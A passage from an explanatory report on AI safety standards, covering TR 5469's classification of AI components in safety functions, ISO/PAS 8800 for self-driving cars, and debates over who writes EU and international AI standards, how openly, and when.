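| A2 | Works in the safety system without making such decisions | It looks for signs that the shutdown valve is sticking |
| B1 and B2 | Helps engineers develop the safety system | It suggests code for the shutdown controller |
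| C | Lies outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | It runs the cooling, which affects how often the shutdown has to act |
| D | Cannot affect the safety function | It writes production reports on a separate computer |

The other rating describes how well engineers can analyse the component. Existing functional safety standards are enough for Class I, which might include a simple formula whose values engineers set by hand. For Class II, those standards cover part of the work, and engineers can fill the gap with additional methods. For Class III, nobody knew of adequate methods when the report came out. Deep learning models usually belong in Class II or III, although the software libraries that run them may be in Class I.

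The two ratings together determine what a company can rely on. At level D, it can use a conventional safeguard designed to existing standards, whatever the class of the AI component. At the other levels, a Class II component needs additional evidence about the model and its data, and the report gives no method for Class III. The example scheme also allows components at levels A to C to learn only during development, so the model cannot change itself in service.

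Level C shows that a conventional safeguard may not be enough if the AI component can place greater demands on it. If an AI controller made the reactor lose its cooling once a year instead of once in ten years, the shutdown would have to be ten times as reliable. The company would need either evidence about the controller's behaviour or a shutdown designed for the worst case.

A human supervisor is a less dependable backup. In an example from TR 5469, a self-driving car slows down for black ice. The driver, who has not noticed the ice and does not understand why the car slowed down, takes over.

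A conventional safeguard works best when a simple device can detect the danger. A light-beam sensor can stop a factory robot when somebody walks into the robot's area, even if a neural network controls the robot. No simple device can reliably recognise a child about to run out from behind a van, and a car that braked for every object near the road would be useless. The maker of a self-driving taxi therefore needs evidence about the model itself.

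ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, sets out how carmakers can assemble that evidence. It extends ISO 26262, which deals with faults, and ISO 21448, which deals with systems that cause danger even when they work as designed. The carmaker starts with a hazard at the level of the whole vehicle and derives requirements for the AI component, such as the distance at which it must detect a child. It then specifies data that cover the relevant conditions, tests the trained model, analyses its errors and builds a safety argument. After sale, the carmaker monitors whether the assumptions still hold.

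The argument can only be as good as the data. If the carmaker never considered children in costumes, its training data and tests may both lack them. The carmaker can reduce its dependence on the model with a fixed check, such as a speed limit of 30 km/h beside parked vans. If the taxi brakes at 6 metres per second squared, this limit cuts its braking distance from about 16 metres at 50 km/h to about 6 metres. The model still has to detect the child, but it can do so later.

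ISO and IEC plan to follow TR 5469 with a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, which, unlike a technical report, can contain requirements. Those requirements could give assessors a firmer basis for judging Class II components. The specification cannot move a model out of Class III, because that would take a new method for showing that the model is safe.

### Who should write the standards, and when

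Some legal scholars want companies and other interested groups to take the lead in setting AI standards. In *Taking Standards Seriously*, Mueller and Yoo (2025) defend voluntary standards set by consensus in open committees. They compare these standards with regulation as it works in practice, since both fall short of the ideal. Developers discover new risks first, and public agencies struggle to hire new PhDs who can earn up to $800,000 a year. Committees can also revise a standard faster than a legislature can change a law. EU lawmakers spent more than a year on an AI Act for systems with a single purpose, then had to rework it when ChatGPT appeared.

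Companies may ignore voluntary standards that cost them money. Mueller and Yoo accept that following a standard on bias may bring a company no quick benefit, but they expect companies to do so anyway because of public criticism, the threat of new regulation and existing law. For instance, if an injured customer sues a company for negligence, the company could cite its compliance with a recognised standard as evidence that it took reasonable care.

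The threat of regulation may be too weak to support this argument. Mueller and Yoo also recommend private standards because hostility to regulators has grown in the United States, but that hostility makes the threat less believable. They rightly argue that regulators will struggle to set performance targets because many AI risks are hard to measure, but a private committee has no better way to measure them. The speed advantage of private standards is also uncertain, given the delays to the European standards.

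Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* describes what happens when no adequate standard exists. Suppose an agency uses AI to look for benefit fraud, and nobody has set an acceptable rate of false accusations. The agency or its supplier writes down how it handles errors. When a wrongly accused family goes to court, that document may become the best available account of what the law requires. The agency or supplier would then, in effect, have written the rule for judging its own system. The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused about 26,000 families of childcare benefit fraud using a risk-scoring algorithm, and no published error limit forced it to stop earlier.

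A useful test for any standard, proposed in a Just Security article, is whether a regulator can judge the provider against something other than the provider's own choices. The article appeared before the Commission cited EN 18286, so its account of missing standards is partly out of date. But EN 18286 does poorly on this test where it lets providers set their own limits, because it gives the regulator no figure to show that a limit is too loose.

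Public authorities have sometimes supplied such a figure. In 1978, US agencies issued guidelines on hiring tests, including a rule of thumb that each group's selection rate should be at least four fifths of the highest group's. If an employer selects 40% of the men who apply and 30% of the women, the ratio is 75%, which is below the 80% threshold, so the test needs a closer look. The same calculation works for a ranking tool, although Just Security notes that the guidelines, written for pencil-and-paper tests, do not fit AI neatly.

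If large companies dominate a standards committee, AI providers could still end up writing their own rules. Lewis and colleagues explain that most participants in standards work come from multinationals that can pay teams of experts, while charities, small companies and academics struggle to keep up. Mueller and Yoo reply that chip makers, cloud companies and model developers often want different things, so they don't vote as one bloc.

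They also suggest requiring consensus within each group of participants. Currently, if civil society groups held 15% of the seats, a committee could record a consensus even if most of them objected, as long as it had tried to resolve their objections. The proposed rule would prevent this, but it would also give every group a veto, which could slow the committee considerably.

Outsiders can't easily judge who shapes the European standards, because the agendas, minutes and membership of JTC 21 are not public. Corporate Europe Observatory asked for transparency rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, including disclosure of consultants' clients. In an April letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho noted that the EU's highest court had recognised an overriding public interest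 in access to finished harmonised standards. The court had not decided whether the same applies to the documents used to prepare them.

The European Ombudsman's decision of 25 November 2026, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, found no maladministration. She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and that it reviews the substance of their work before approving it. She still encouraged the Commission to press them for more openness and suggested how. The Ombudsman cannot order the Commission to follow such suggestions.

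The European Commission has more influence over the finished text than over the committee, because it can refuse to cite a standard that falls short of the law. In its reply, the Commission reported that seven of its officials were registered as observers in JTC 21 and that about a dozen had reviewed all the drafts in February 2025. Publishing the names of the experts' employers would let outsiders see whether companies that sell ranking tools had opposed a stated limit on unequal rankings, but it would not give a small charity the time or money to argue for such a limit.

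Even an open and balanced committee can set standards too early. Mueller and Yoo give the example of Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a set of computer network standards that ISO planned in the 1980s with the support of many governments. Its designers specified much of OSI before anyone had shown what would work in practice, and it became too complicated. The Internet Engineering Task Force looked for working software before it approved a standard, and networks adopted its protocols instead. Mueller and Yoo fear that premature AI standards will either go unused or give an illusion of safety.

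For AI, a standard that gives an illusion of safety is more dangerous than a cumbersome one. Engineers could see that OSI was cumbersome and choose something else, but customers may not notice a weak safety test until somebody gets hurt. The weak test could also gain legal backing if it became part of a harmonised standard, because a provider that meets such a standard is presumed to conform with the legal requirements it covers. The European Parliament or a member state can formally object to a cited standard, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation, but somebody first has to show what is wrong with the standard.

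Waiting has a drawback too, because it leaves providers to write their own rules for longer. Drafters can limit the damage from acting early by keeping the attack library separate from the main text, so they can update it more often. They can also publish a document that expires. ISO withdraws a publicly available specification, such as ISO/PAS 8800, after six years at most unless it has become another kind of standard.

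### Drafting, research and legal power

More drafting will remove some of these obstacles, while others need a scientific advance or a decision by lawmakers:

| Obstacle | What would remove it | Who could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratories get different results | Shared test conditions and a rule for reporting variation | Drafters |
| Providers do not know when to retest | A trigger agreed in advance | Drafters |
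| A use such as recruitment has no limits | A sector profile | Drafters, once somebody with authority decides how much harm is tolerable |
| Test results do not predict new attacks | A better measure of resistance | Researchers |
| Engineers cannot analyse a Class III model | A method for showing that it is safe enough | Researchers |
| Providers choose their own acceptable risk | Power to set the level or reject the provider's choice | Lawmakers |
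| Committees work in private | A duty to publish minutes and affiliations | Lawmakers, or the standards bodies themselves |

The recruitment profile combines technical questions with a value judgment. Engineers can explain how to compare rankings and how many applications to test, but they have no special authority to decide whether applicants who took parental leave may rank 1% or 5% lower. If lawmakers leave that decision to a committee, it will look like a technical detail.

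Deadlines also help with some obstacles more than others. A committee can agree on a retesting rule by a set date if its members spend enough time on it, but a deadline for measuring resistance to new attacks would probably produce another clause like the one in ETSI's EN 304 223, which requires AI systems to withstand attacks without saying how to measure whether they do.
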